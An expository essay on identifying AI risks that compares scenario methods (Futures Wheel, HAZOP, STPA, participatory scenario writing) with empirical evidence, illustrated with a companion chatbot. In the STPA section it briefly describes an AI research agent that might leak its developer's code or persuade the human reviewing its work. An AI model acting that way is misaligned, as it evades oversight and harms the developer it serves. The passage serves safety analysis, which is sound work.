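# Scenario analysis and empirical evaluation as ways of identifying AI risks

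## What it means to identify an AI risk

Anyone who builds, sells or regulates an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to work out how it could hurt people or damage the institutions they depend on. Engineers call the first part of that work risk identification, and they do it in two main ways. In scenario analysis, they reason in advance, through a narrative or a structured exercise, about how a system could lead to harm. In empirical evaluation, they start from records of past incidents, documents that developers publish about their systems, and tests of the systems themselves.

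The two methods give quite different pictures of the same product. Take a companion chatbot, which offers conversation and emotional support at any hour, mostly to people who feel lonely. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had language models explore the consequences of such a chatbot using the Futures Wheel, an exercise that starts from one change and maps its effects in successive rounds. In one resulting entry, reliance on AI emotional support becomes entrenched across the world, increasing isolation and worsening mental health. In another, traditional support networks weaken and people turn further towards technology. Together, the entries describe a loop in which isolated people rely on the chatbot and become more isolated as a result. The exercise can identify this risk without anyone observing a harmed user, but the entries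 don't specify how many people would be affected, how fast, or what the chatbot would do to cause the harm.

Suppose a newspaper reports on a nineteen-year-old who stopped seeing his friends over one winter, spent most nights talking to his companion chatbot, and went into hospital after the company changed the model and the character he knew disappeared. (This case and the next are invented.) An incident record, a database entry describing such an event, would list one person, one product, a date and an injury. A reader could not tell from it whether the chatbot drew him away from his friends or he had already withdrawn from them, or whether this happens to one user in a hundred or one in ten million.

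To investigate the same worry, a tester might script 1,000 conversations in which the user mentions plans to go out, then count the replies that press the user to stay and talk. If 120 replies do so, the rate is 12 per cent. That is a firm measure of how the chatbot responds to those scripts, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot makes people lonely, because the tester has observed only the clinging replies and has assumed that they lead to isolation.

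### Harm, risk and the words around them

The Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk" soon after its founding, but after four years the committee gave up and advised authors to choose their own definitions and explain them (Kaplan 1997, *The Words of Risk Analysis*). Standards still define the word differently. The general standard ISO 31000 treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, while the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al. 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Under ISO 31000, the chance that a companion chatbot sells better than its maker expected counts as a risk. Work on AI safety mostly needs the narrower definition in Guide 51.

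In that sense a *harm* is damage that has happened to people, property, institutions or the environment. A *risk* is a possible harm, and a full description covers how it could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did, so the hospital case is an incident even before anyone has established the cause. A *test* is a trial in which someone runs an existing system under chosen conditions and records what it does. A *stakeholder* is anyone who builds, uses, regulates or is affected by a system. The chatbot's stakeholders include the friends who no longer see the young man, even though they have never opened the app.

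Ziosi and colleagues adopt the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of risk identification as the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks", including their sources, the events that could occur, and the causes and possible consequences of those events. Identification comes first because an analyst can't assign a probability to a risk that nobody has named. The analyst then estimates how likely and how serious each risk is, which is called risk analysis, and someone decides whether that level of risk is acceptable, which is called risk evaluation. In practice the stages overlap, and Ziosi and colleagues note that many identification techniques are also used for analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

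### Risk as a set of triplets

The definition that most helps in comparing the two methods comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argue that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers makes a triplet, and the risk is the whole collection:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

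Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage, which need not be a single quantity. In an example Kaplan later gave, a fire or explosion has a likelihood of 0.01 per cent and results in a loss of $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and a damaged reputation.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". Suppose a companion service faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously harming 1,000 users, and also the certainty of seriously harming one. Multiplication gives one expected victim in each case, though few people would treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick keep the full distribution instead. They arrange the scenarios from mildest to worst, choose them so that they do not overlap, and for each one compute

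Pᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ + … + p_N

which is the probability of damage at least as bad as xᵢ. Plotted against damage, these values form a "risk curve", and a rare catastrophe remains visible at its far end.

Scenario analysis mainly supplies the first element, s. The Futures Wheel entries on dependence describe a course of events but attach no number to it. Tests and records mainly supply the other two elements, likelihood and consequence. The invented test yields a frequency, though only for one step of the scenario, and the invented hospital report yields a consequence, an actual injury. Records are weaker evidence of likelihood than they may seem. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so the events in them may be those that drew the most attention rather than the most probable or severe.

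The division has exceptions in both directions. A tester who stumbles on a behaviour that nobody expected adds a scenario to the list, as does a journalist who reports an unfamiliar kind of injury. Scenario analysts can also attach likelihoods. Fröhling and colleagues asked 170 experts to rate the risks that their language models had generated, and the average likelihood was above 3.5 on a five-point scale for all four products studied. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief, which people can hold even about an event that has never happened. The experts' ratings are degrees of belief, whereas a test measures a frequency, and someone still has to judge how far that frequency applies to ordinary use.

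Some researchers think the triplet leaves out too much. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, studied a system in which an AI model warns human operators of hydrogen leaks during ship refuelling. They found no term in the standard risk expressions for how well the model, its operators and the organisation around them work together, so they add a factor between 0 and 2 that raises the risk when the three are badly matched. They also discuss a formula from Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety, which multiplies the probability and severity of each hazard by people's exposure and vulnerability to it and adds up the results. This formula accounts for people, but it reduces risk to a single number, which Kaplan and Garrick rejected. For identification, it is simpler to include the people in the scenario, s. "The chatbot discourages a user who has recently lost a partner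 from going out, at a company that rewards its staff for longer conversations" is a better scenario than "The chatbot discourages a user from going out", and it needs no new variable. Flehmig and colleagues do show how easily an analyst who thinks in terms of component failures will leave these details out.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The timing of a search for risks matters as much as the method. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people must know that the effects exist or are coming, and they must be able to change the technology. He thought these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, but once the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge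 Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the loss of control to people and institutions that adjust their behaviour to a technology, because those who benefit from its continued use then resist efforts to control it.

A companion chatbot is easiest to change before launch, when a designer can decide in an afternoon whether the character will ever tell users that it misses them. Some years later, users have arranged their evenings around the character, the company has built its revenue on it, and removing the trait can itself do harm, as in the invented hospital case. Fröhling and colleagues place companion chatbots at the top of a nine-point scale of technological readiness, which means that the easiest time to change them has largely passed. They also studied an app for arranging assisted dying,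 which they place at level 2, a bare concept. Its designers could still change anything about it, but they have no users to learn from.

The ability to update every copy of a chatbot overnight only partly frees a company from Collingridge's dilemma. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, observes that a few general-purpose models now underpin applications in many sectors, so one fault can spread to all of them. It adds that repairs after release disrupt the services that depend on the model, and that the measures available at that stage have limited effect. The dilemma is best taken as a tendency whose strength varies with the product, since a companion app with a thousand users is still easy to alter.

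The dilemma also distinguishes the methods by when they can be used. Analysts can write scenarios before a system exists. Tests need a working system, but they don't require anyone to have been harmed. Incident records begin only after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, and by then the system is usually harder to change. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the separate dispute over how much of this evidence a government should wait for before it acts.

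### Recorded, foreseen and unforeseen risks

Risks fall into three kinds, depending on what people know about them. A *recorded* risk has produced at least one documented harm or near miss. A *foreseen* risk is one that somebody has described but nobody has yet seen happen. An *unforeseen* risk is not on any list. Fröhling and colleagues found that their exercise on companion chatbots mostly identified risks already documented in the literature, such as overreliance on the chatbot for social support. The risk that such dependence will weaken health systems and social cohesion worldwide is so far only foreseen. A single warning may therefore combine a recorded small-scale risk with a foreseen large-scale one, and evidence for the first does not establish the second.

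Whether a risk is unforeseen depends on who is assessing it. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of people in Los Angeles who put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching inside was not risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was. Similarly, a risk missing from a developer's list can be obvious to a nurse or a parent. Kaplan and Garrick add that awareness itself reduces risk, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger than one who does not. Identifying a risk can therefore help even before anyone estimates it.

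Another problem is that a list of scenarios is never complete. Kaplan and Garrick discuss the criticism that the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known analysis of nuclear power, could cover only finitely many of infinitely many possible scenarios, and that the ones to fear are those nobody thought of. They accept this point about analysis but reject the conclusion that society should therefore build no reactors, because the list of scenarios for every alternative is also incomplete. They instead add a category, s_N₊₁, for all scenarios not otherwise listed. An analyst can then ask what probability to assign to that category, and always has one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in it has happened yet.

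For AI, that evidence is thin. Companion chatbots have been in mass use for only a few years, and developers keep replacing the models underneath them, so a year without reported harm from one model is weak evidence about the next. Dependence may also build up slowly and in private, and could be well under way before a reporter would notice anything. Kaplan makes a related point about laboratory mice. If a hundred mice receive a low dose and none falls ill, the true rate of illness is probably not high, but the trial cannot distinguish one very small rate from another. When a product has millions of users, even a very small rate of injury can mean many injured people.

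The same gap makes *coverage*, the share of important risks named using a given method, hard to measure. Researchers can count the named risks but not the total, which includes an unknown number in s_N₊₁. They can compare one list with another, or an old list with the harms that came later, but neither comparison measures coverage.

### The practices in current use

Bengio and colleagues list seven example practices for identifying risks from general-purpose AI. Three of them are forward-looking. In scenario planning, analysts develop plausible futures and ask how risks would arise in them. In threat modelling, they map how an attacker or a weakness could lead to harm, as Meta does to anticipate misuse of its models. In forecasting, they use past and present data to predict future developments. Bug bounty programmes are empirical, since developers pay outsiders to find and report flaws in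 systems that already run. A fishbone diagram traces an event, real or imagined, back to its possible causes. Expert consultation draws on specialists, users and affected communities, who may offer either experience or conjecture. A risk taxonomy, which is an organised catalogue of risk categories, helps a team avoid blind spots, although Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier researchers' warning that it can give a false sense of completeness.

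These seven leave out most testing. Bengio and colleagues put benchmarks, model evaluations and red teaming (in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully) under risk analysis, and incident reporting under risk governance. But they also write that comprehensive identification typically includes testing whether a model has specific dangerous capabilities, and that red teams can explore new risk factors. A red team that finds an unlisted behaviour has identified a risk, even if its work is classed as risk analysis. Bengio and colleagues say identification should account for both well-understood risks and possible future ones that remain uncertain or poorly described. They consider this particularly important for general-purpose AI, many of whose risks may not yet be observable.

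## How scenario analysis produces a list of risks

Scenario analysis ranges from writing stories about the future to filling in engineers' tables, and its procedures differ most in whether they reason forwards or backwards. Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques from other high-risk industries in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They class scenario analysis as forward reasoning, because a team starts from present trends and works out what might follow. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to reason backwards from an outcome that nobody wants to the decisions that could let it happen. A team that works backwards tends to describe the routes to a harm more exactly, but it mostly finds routes to harms it has already written down, while working forwards may lead it to a harm that nobody had in mind at the start.

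### Narrative scenarios

Koessler and Schuett describe a common version of the method in which a team picks a few driving forces, meaning events or trends that could shape the future, and writes a story for each consistent combination of their values. For example, two forces with two values each give four stories. The team then goes through the stories, sometimes in a separate workshop, and lists the risks that would arise or get worse in each one.

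A hypothetical companion-chatbot company might build its scenarios around two uncertainties: whether its income depends on how long users talk, and whether doctors refer patients to the app. In the scenario where both are true, a medical practice with a long waiting list refers a widower to the chatbot. A year later he is well enough to stop, but nobody has told him, because the practice has closed his file and the company earns more while he keeps using the app. This scenario contains at least two risks: a patient whose treatment never ends, and a health service that pays for his dependence. Neither risk appears in the scenario where users pay a flat fee and doctors ignore the app, so the team also learns which conditions the risks depend on.

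The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, built scenarios in this way on a much larger scale between August 2024 and April 2025, for a project called *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its staff began with 25 parameters that could change major policy or investment decisions. They cut these to nine by dropping those that mostly caused or resulted from others. For instance, they dropped job losses because these depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Each remaining parameter could be true or false. "Automated AI R&D", for example, counted as true if AI agents could speed up overall AI research and development at least threefold. The nine parameters allowed 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The staff removed combinations containing pairs or triplets of values that they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten narratives.

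Those judgements matter because rejecting one pair of values removes a quarter of all the combinations, or 128 of the 512. For example, the staff rejected an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because they thought AI would probably not become a national-security priority without that automation. Anyone who thinks governments could race for other reasons would keep those 128 futures. The staff also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows. They did so because they thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted a manageable number of stories, not because they considered these futures unlikely.

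A group of 20 experts then commented on the drafts. The staff had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after the feedback they added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff. According to Koessler and Schuett, a general weakness of the technique is that it comes with no guidance on how to choose or combine driving forces, so the result depends on what the participants happen to know.

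A story can also start from a proposed remedy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends this as a test of policy proposals. The proposer tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each turn what happens next and whether every government and company is still following its own incentives. The group, which also wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, found a fault in its own plan this way. In its draft, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development. The writers then noticed that a robust agreement would need technology for verifying compliance, much of which did not exist, so they added a crash programme to build it. They had identified a risk that the remedy would fail, which a team thinking only about the AI system could easily miss.

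How a policy is judged still depends on the scenario used to assess it. AI Futures Project argues that legal liability for AI harms would do little in a future where two developers race and the leader suspects that its own system has goals nobody intended. It accepts that someone who worries mainly about malicious users might judge liability differently. It also says that a plausible scenario is a minimum requirement for a policy and does not show that the policy is good.

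### The Futures Wheel

The Futures Wheel needs less preparation because the team doesn't have to combine driving forces. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes the procedure. The team writes a central trend in the middle and asks, "If this trend occurs, what happens next?" They add an answer to the first ring only if everyone agrees it is plausible. They then ask the same question about each answer to fill a second ring, and again to fill a third.

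For products such as a companion chatbot, Govers and colleagues used "the AI use becomes mainstream" as the central trend. Participants then colour-coded each entry as a benefit, a risk or neutral, grouped the entries, and proposed remedies for the risks. The researchers preferred a structured exercise to open brainstorming because in open sessions people must wait their turn to speak, and some hold back for fear of being judged.

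Suppose a team puts "companion chatbots become mainstream" at the centre. In the first ring, it might write that people who feel lonely in the evening talk to the chatbot instead of ringing someone. In the second, their friends and relatives get fewer calls and make fewer themselves, and hardly anyone books a visit from the local befriending service. In the third, the town closes the service for lack of demand, which harms an elderly woman who has never used a chatbot, because she loses her weekly visitor. Another branch might begin with a shy man who rehearses a difficult conversation with the chatbot and then asks his landlord to fix the boiler, which the team would colour as a benefit.

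If every entry in a wheel leads to three more, the three rings hold 3, 9 and 27 entries. About 70 per cent of the 39 entries are then in the outer ring, where the team is guessing about consequences of consequences. Most of the effects on whole towns or health services also appear in that ring.

### HAZOP and its guide words

Engineers have more disciplined ways of prompting ideas. The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) dates from the 1970s and is common in chemical and other process industries. A HAZOP team goes through a design part by part and combines each part with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". Each combination suggests a deviation from what the designers intended. For example, "more" applied to a pipe suggests too much flow, and the team discusses what could cause that and what its effects would be.

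*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the technique to systems that contain machine learning. It divides the system into nodes, each a function the system performs, and applies the guide words to each node's attributes. For the companion chatbot, one node could be "reply when the user says goodnight". With "no", the chatbot doesn't reply, and the user lies awake wondering why. With "more", it replies with three new questions, and the user stays up another hour. With "other than", it replies in the wrong character's voice. With "early", it says goodnight while the user is still describing a bad day.

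Most deviations on such a list will be trivial and dull to go through. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues of ten operating companies in the early 1990s, points out that the same accident can come up under several guide words. The repetition gives a team a second chance to notice it, but can also bore people until they stop offering ideas. A large majority of the companies had modified the industry's guidelines, and only a minority recorded an entry for every guide word. When an entry is missing, an outsider cannot tell whether the team found the deviation harmless or never discussed it.

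Rushton and colleagues also see reason to carry out a HAZOP on a plant that has run for years, because some safety devices must fail so rarely that fifteen years of satisfactory operation would not show they are reliable enough.

HAZOP is based on the assumption that problems arise only when something deviates from the design. This fits chatbots badly, because a companion chatbot can hurt a lonely user while doing just what its designers intended, which is to be pleasant to talk to at any hour. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out more generally that a loss can occur even when every component in a system works properly, and STPA is meant for such cases.

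### STPA and one control loop

In STPA, engineers treat harm as the result of inadequate control, whether or not any part has broken. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the analysis in four stages.

1. The analysts list the losses and the hazards. A *loss* is harm, damage or cost that stakeholders find unacceptable. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it.
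2. They draw the *control structure*. It contains controllers, which may be people, teams or programs, the commands they give (control actions), the processes they control, and the feedback that comes back.
3. They look for *unsafe control actions*. For each command they ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong duration.
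4. They write *loss scenarios*, which explain why each unsafe action might happen.

Analysts turn a hazard into a safety constraint by inverting it. This step is mechanical, and the resulting constraints can be very broad. For example, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a constraint that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. Few people would object to that, but it is harder to find out how a real organisation might break it, which analysts do in the later stages.

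In a small loop from the companion company, again invented, the loss is serious psychological injury to a user. One hazard is that a user who relies on the character loses it with no other support in place. The worst-case conditions might be a recent bereavement or a week when the user's family is away. Another hazard is that the chatbot presses isolated users to keep talking. The product team is the controller and the live chatbot is the controlled process. The control action is "replace the model", and the feedback consists of session lengths, ratings and complaints.

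| Situation | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The team keeps a model that presses isolated users to stay | Long sessions look like satisfaction in the team's figures |
| Given | The team replaces the model, and the character changes for users who rely on it | The new model passes every test, but no test covers the character's manner |
| Wrong time or order | The team switches models over a holiday weekend, before telling users | The release follows a sales deadline, and support staff hear of it afterwards |
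| Wrong duration | The team runs the old model alongside the new one for only two days | The team sets the period to suit the average user, who would hardly notice |

None of these rows involves a malfunction. The hospital case in the previous section, in which a young man lost the character he knew, could have come from the second row. The first two rows also conflict, since the team can cause harm both by replacing the model and by leaving it alone. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a finer checklist, in which a control action may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The paper found language models effective at working through such a list, likely because it breaks the job into small, similar questions.

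The two exercises produced different risks because each procedure makes some risks easier to find. The wheel led to the closed befriending service, which has no row in the STPA table because nothing the product team does to the model directly closes a town's service. The table led to the two-day changeover, which a wheel team would be less likely to find because a team that starts from "companion chatbots become mainstream" has little reason to think about release schedules. Either procedure could still find the other's risk, since a wider STPA could treat the town council as a controller and a wheel team might happen to include a former product manager.

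### What STPA adds to developers' threat lists

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that name the threats they plan for. According to Mylius, these frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. He applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The sketch was about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code.

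Mylius reports several kinds of causes that the sketch had not made explicit. Commercial pressure might lead staff to delay a shutdown. The agent might persuade the human who reviews its work. A reset of the agent's memory might fail without anyone checking whether it worked. He claims that STPA can reveal factors that unstructured discussion may miss and helps find problems in systems whose parts all work as designed. He adds that analysts can trace each cause to a particular hazard and loss, so they know what to revise when the system changes.

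STPA mainly adds causes to the list. In the demonstration, Mylius took the hazards from a threat model that he assumed already existed. STPA then helped him explain how a known threat could come about, though he suggests that the results might also point to new areas of risk. He concedes that the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and that other systematic methods might find the same causes. No second team examined the same system without STPA, so we can't tell from the study how many of these causes an ordinary workshop would have missed. Mylius proposes a pilot inside a company that would make this comparison and track the cost. The best evidence he cites that STPA is useful in practice comes from a Google project on service reliability. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major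 incidents. This is encouraging, but outages of online services are an easier target than injuries to users.

### How researchers use and check scenarios

Scenario methods have become popular in computing research, but few researchers use them mainly to find risks. For *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues screened 555 records, nearly all from the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library, and kept 59 full papers that explored the future of an emerging technology. Forty of the 59 came out between 2022 and 2024, and 21 were mainly about AI. The most common purpose, in 22 papers, was to learn what stakeholders need and value. Anticipating threats and risks was the primary purpose of only ten papers, including four about AI, all published in 2024.

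When the researchers in these papers evaluated a scenario, they usually did so by collecting opinions. In three papers the authors wrote and evaluated the scenarios by themselves. In another 17, participants helped to create the scenarios, and in 12 of those the people who wrote them also evaluated them. Outside evaluators were more common where researchers merely consulted participants: 14 of 21 such papers used evaluators who had not written the scenarios. (The people who take part also affect which risks come up, as the next section explains.)

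Barnett and colleagues recorded the number of evaluators in each study and their expertise, but not whether the imagined events later happened. It would have been too early to tell for the papers from 2024. Still, the review offers no evidence on whether such scenarios are accurate. It also leaves out most of futures studies and law, where researchers may check their scenarios differently.

### Where the method breaks

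People who search for risks tend to begin with the ones they know. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation*, ran Futures Wheel sessions on a companion chatbot with 40 young users in 11 teams. Some teams started from a list that AI practitioners had written in earlier workshops, and others from a list that language models had produced while playing a network of different stakeholders. Teams with the second list named more risks overall and more systemic risks. This supports the tool, as Zhou and colleagues conclude, but it also means that a wheel depends heavily on what the team reads beforehand. Even with a better starting list, the team is still influenced by the risks on it. The rule of unanimity probably makes this worse, because one doubter can strike out an unfamiliar risk, while a familiar one such as privacy meets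 no objection.

Stories also have the opposite fault, since a good one can make an improbable event feel likely. AI Futures Project attributes this to the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. But a chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If three steps each have a 70 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole chain has a 34 per cent chance, and ten steps at 90 per cent give 35 per cent. A wheel team that finds every step plausible may therefore have described a chain of events that probably won't happen. The harm itself may still be likely, because other routes can lead to it, as when a befriending service closes because its funding runs out.

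What analysts find depends largely on the system boundary, which defines what the analysis includes. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that HAZOP results become questionable when the boundary is too large or badly defined. Mylius drew his boundary around the AI company, and all six losses in his example are the company's own, such as lost intellectual property, fines and damage to its reputation. A list like this would count a user's injury only as a loss to the company, such as a lawsuit. Mylius notes that a full analysis could consider other stakeholders, and gives national security as an example.

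Analysts can also leave their own tools outside the boundary of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) observes that hazard analysis with language models always examines the target system and never the tool that performs the analysis. The paper applies STPA to the tool and identifies hazards in its use, including that someone emails a safety report with unresolved errors.

None of the methods gives a team a way to know when it has finished. The wheel stops at three rings by convention, and the Centre for Future Generations settled on about ten narratives to avoid overwhelming its readers. A team using HAZOP or STPA can fill in every cell of a table, but that doesn't make the analysis complete, because the team decides how many nodes or control actions to include and each unsafe action can have any number of causes. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* describes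 a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations or go into too much detail. In practice, teams stop when they run out of time or patience. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published scenarios of AI risk, taken together, are not yet comprehensive either. Most cover one area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and they usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

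The most serious weakness of these procedures is that they cannot show that a scenario is true. A team can check that a scenario is consistent, that everyone finds it plausible and that outside experts agree, but a false scenario can pass all three checks. The STPA table above would be the same even if no user had ever become attached to a character. Evidence about attachment has to come from tests or from the records of actual harms discussed later.

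### Possibilities and predictions

Defenders of scenario analysis reply that this criticism mistakes its purpose. Barnett and colleagues, summarising the literature, say that scenarios help people consider the uncertainties they are likely to face, rather than predict the future. The Centre for Future Generations calls its scenarios "not predictive" and chose not to give them likelihoods, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and think about the decisions that could lead there. Koessler and Schuett say there is little evidence that scenarios from this technique come true, but they still recommend it because it helps people prepare for several futures. They add that a company can treat a scenario as a warning sign if events begin to follow it.

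The reply is a good answer to anyone who faults a scenario simply because it did not happen. A scenario that never happens can still be useful, like a fire drill in a year without fires. But the reply doesn't cover every scenario. Barnett and colleagues cite a standard distinction between predictive scenarios (what will happen), explorative scenarios (what can happen), and normative scenarios (how to reach a chosen target). AI Futures Project describes *AI 2027* as a "descriptive forecast", so readers can fairly compare it with events.

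People who use scenarios to explore possibilities also rely on judgements of likelihood. The Centre for Future Generations gave its final scenarios no probabilities, but its staff had already discarded combinations they found implausible. A team filling in a wheel does much the same when it rejects an entry. Touzet and colleagues add that scenarios without any estimate of likelihood or severity cannot support real trade-offs, because a company with money for two safeguards and a list of forty risks has to rank them somehow. Teams could at least record what they discarded and why, as the Centre for Future Generations did for several combinations, so that readers who disagree with a judgement can restore the missing futures.

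## Who takes part in scenario exercises and what they find

A scenario exercise can only list a risk that somebody taking part thinks of. How likely that is depends on how many people take part and who they are, and a simple model shows how the two trade off. Suppose a share p of some population would name a given risk if asked. One person drawn from that population misses the risk with probability 1 − p, and k people who think independently all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that the group names the risk is therefore

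P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A companion-chatbot company that replaces its model may hurt users who relied on the old character. If 2 per cent of the general public would name this risk, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one person in a group of 30 would do so. If 40 per cent of people who have talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year would name it, a group of five has about a 92 per cent chance. (Both shares are invented.) The company would need 127 members of the public to do as well as those five users. Replacing three of the 30 members of the public with nightly users would raise that group's chance from 45 to 87 per cent.

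### When members think alike

Members of real groups are seldom independent in the way the formula assumes. Suppose the staff at one company in ten have heard of a user hurt by a model change, and a fifth of them would name the risk, while nobody at the other nine companies would. On average, 2 per cent of people would still name it, but a group of 30 from one randomly chosen company would do so only about 10 per cent of the time. Adding more people from the same company would barely raise that chance, because nine times out of ten the group comes from a company where nobody would name the risk.

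Members also influence each other. If everyone repeats the first speaker, a group of 30 does no better than one person, and the chance falls back to 2 per cent. But influence can also help. When one user mentions that she misses her chatbot's old jokes, another may remember a friend who took the change much harder. We can't tell from the formula which effect is stronger in a given group.

It also doesn't cover what happens after somebody voices the idea. The Futures Wheel requires the group to accept each entry unanimously. If one person in a group of five proposes an unfamiliar risk, and each of the other four independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting it, the group keeps it 41 per cent of the time.

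The same arithmetic applies to imaginary risks, so a larger and more varied group will also raise more false alarms. Nobody can measure p for a risk that no one has named, so a company can't use the formula to work out how many people to invite, though the formula is still a reason to spend a limited budget on people with different experiences.

### Participatory scenario writing

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) argue in *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* that risk-based regulation depends on methods for anticipating how AI may affect a diverse public. They propose that people from many parts of society write the scenarios. They had already described the method in a shorter paper, *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2024), which begins with their criticisms of current impact assessments.

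Their main complaint is that whoever runs an assessment has the power to decide which effects to examine and which values take priority, and that the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act leave much of this to technology providers. A provider may then concentrate on the risks that disturb its business least. Assessors also rely heavily on published literature, company reports and expert judgement, but experts can miss harms outside their own experience. Numerical measures favour effects that are easy to count. The two laws require assessment only of known or "reasonably foreseeable" risks, so an assessor can comply without looking further.

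The proposed exercise can be a survey or a workshop. Organisers recruit developers, professionals who deploy the technology, and ordinary users, including members of marginalised groups. They explain what the technology can and cannot do, where it seems to be heading, and what makes a good story. Each participant then works alone to write a story about the technology's future effects and answer questions about it, such as what could prevent the harm or whether a proposed law would help. Researchers sort the harms into themes and may count how often each theme comes up, but they keep quotations to preserve the circumstances. With a large enough sample, they can also check whether people of different ages or backgrounds fear different things.

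A hypothetical participant who works as a night nurse might write about a companion app that goes offline for maintenance at 4 a.m. because the company found that hardly anyone uses it then. She uses it at that hour, at the end of a bad shift. An engineer could find this risk by looking at the maintenance schedule, but would first have to think about who might be awake and using the app.

Writing alone also helps to keep participants independent, which is an advantage under the formula, but the shared briefing makes them less so. If every participant reads that chatbots sometimes give false medical advice, many stories will contain false medical advice, and a high count may reflect the briefing more than anyone's experience. Kieslich and colleagues concede that biased instructions can produce equally biased stories, and they ask organisers to think carefully about what, and how much, they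 tell participants.

Kieslich and colleagues anticipate other objections. One is that stories yield no standard metric, while industry and standards bodies prefer fixed numbers. The researchers agree that goodwill won't overcome this preference and say lawmakers should require such methods. A legal requirement would get companies to run the exercise, but it wouldn't help anyone compare two products, because the number of stories that mention a harm doesn't show how likely it is. Another objection is cost, because organisers must pay many participants and then read everything they write. The researchers reply that protecting people from serious harm need not be cheap. That is reasonable, but a small company that can afford either 200 stories or 1,000 scripted tests still has to choose between them.

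The hardest objection is that some marginalised groups may be unable or unwilling to take part, and those who do may have good reason to distrust the organisers. Kieslich and colleagues recommend building trust, learning the community's history, and involving researchers from different cultural backgrounds in the design and analysis. Organisers who do this still won't know what the absent people would have written. For example, a lonely user who is ashamed of his chatbot is among the least likely to volunteer for a study of it.

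Kieslich and colleagues also claim that the method can identify unknown future effects. A story can't contain a risk its writer has never thought of, so "unknown" must mean unknown to the people running the assessment. Finding such risks would still be useful, but the 2024 paper doesn't compare the risks in the stories with an expert list or with later harms. The claim that the method finds more therefore rests only on reasoning about how it works.

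### People and agents fill in the same wheel

Fröhling and colleagues compared different sources directly. Their study covered four uses of AI: the companion chatbot and assisted-dying app described earlier, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, and a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative. For each use, six agents separately filled in a Futures Wheel. Each agent was a copy of the language model GPT-4.1 mini with an assigned attitude to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. The researchers ran this 30 times per use. Models then sorted the results into risks and benefits and removed duplicates.

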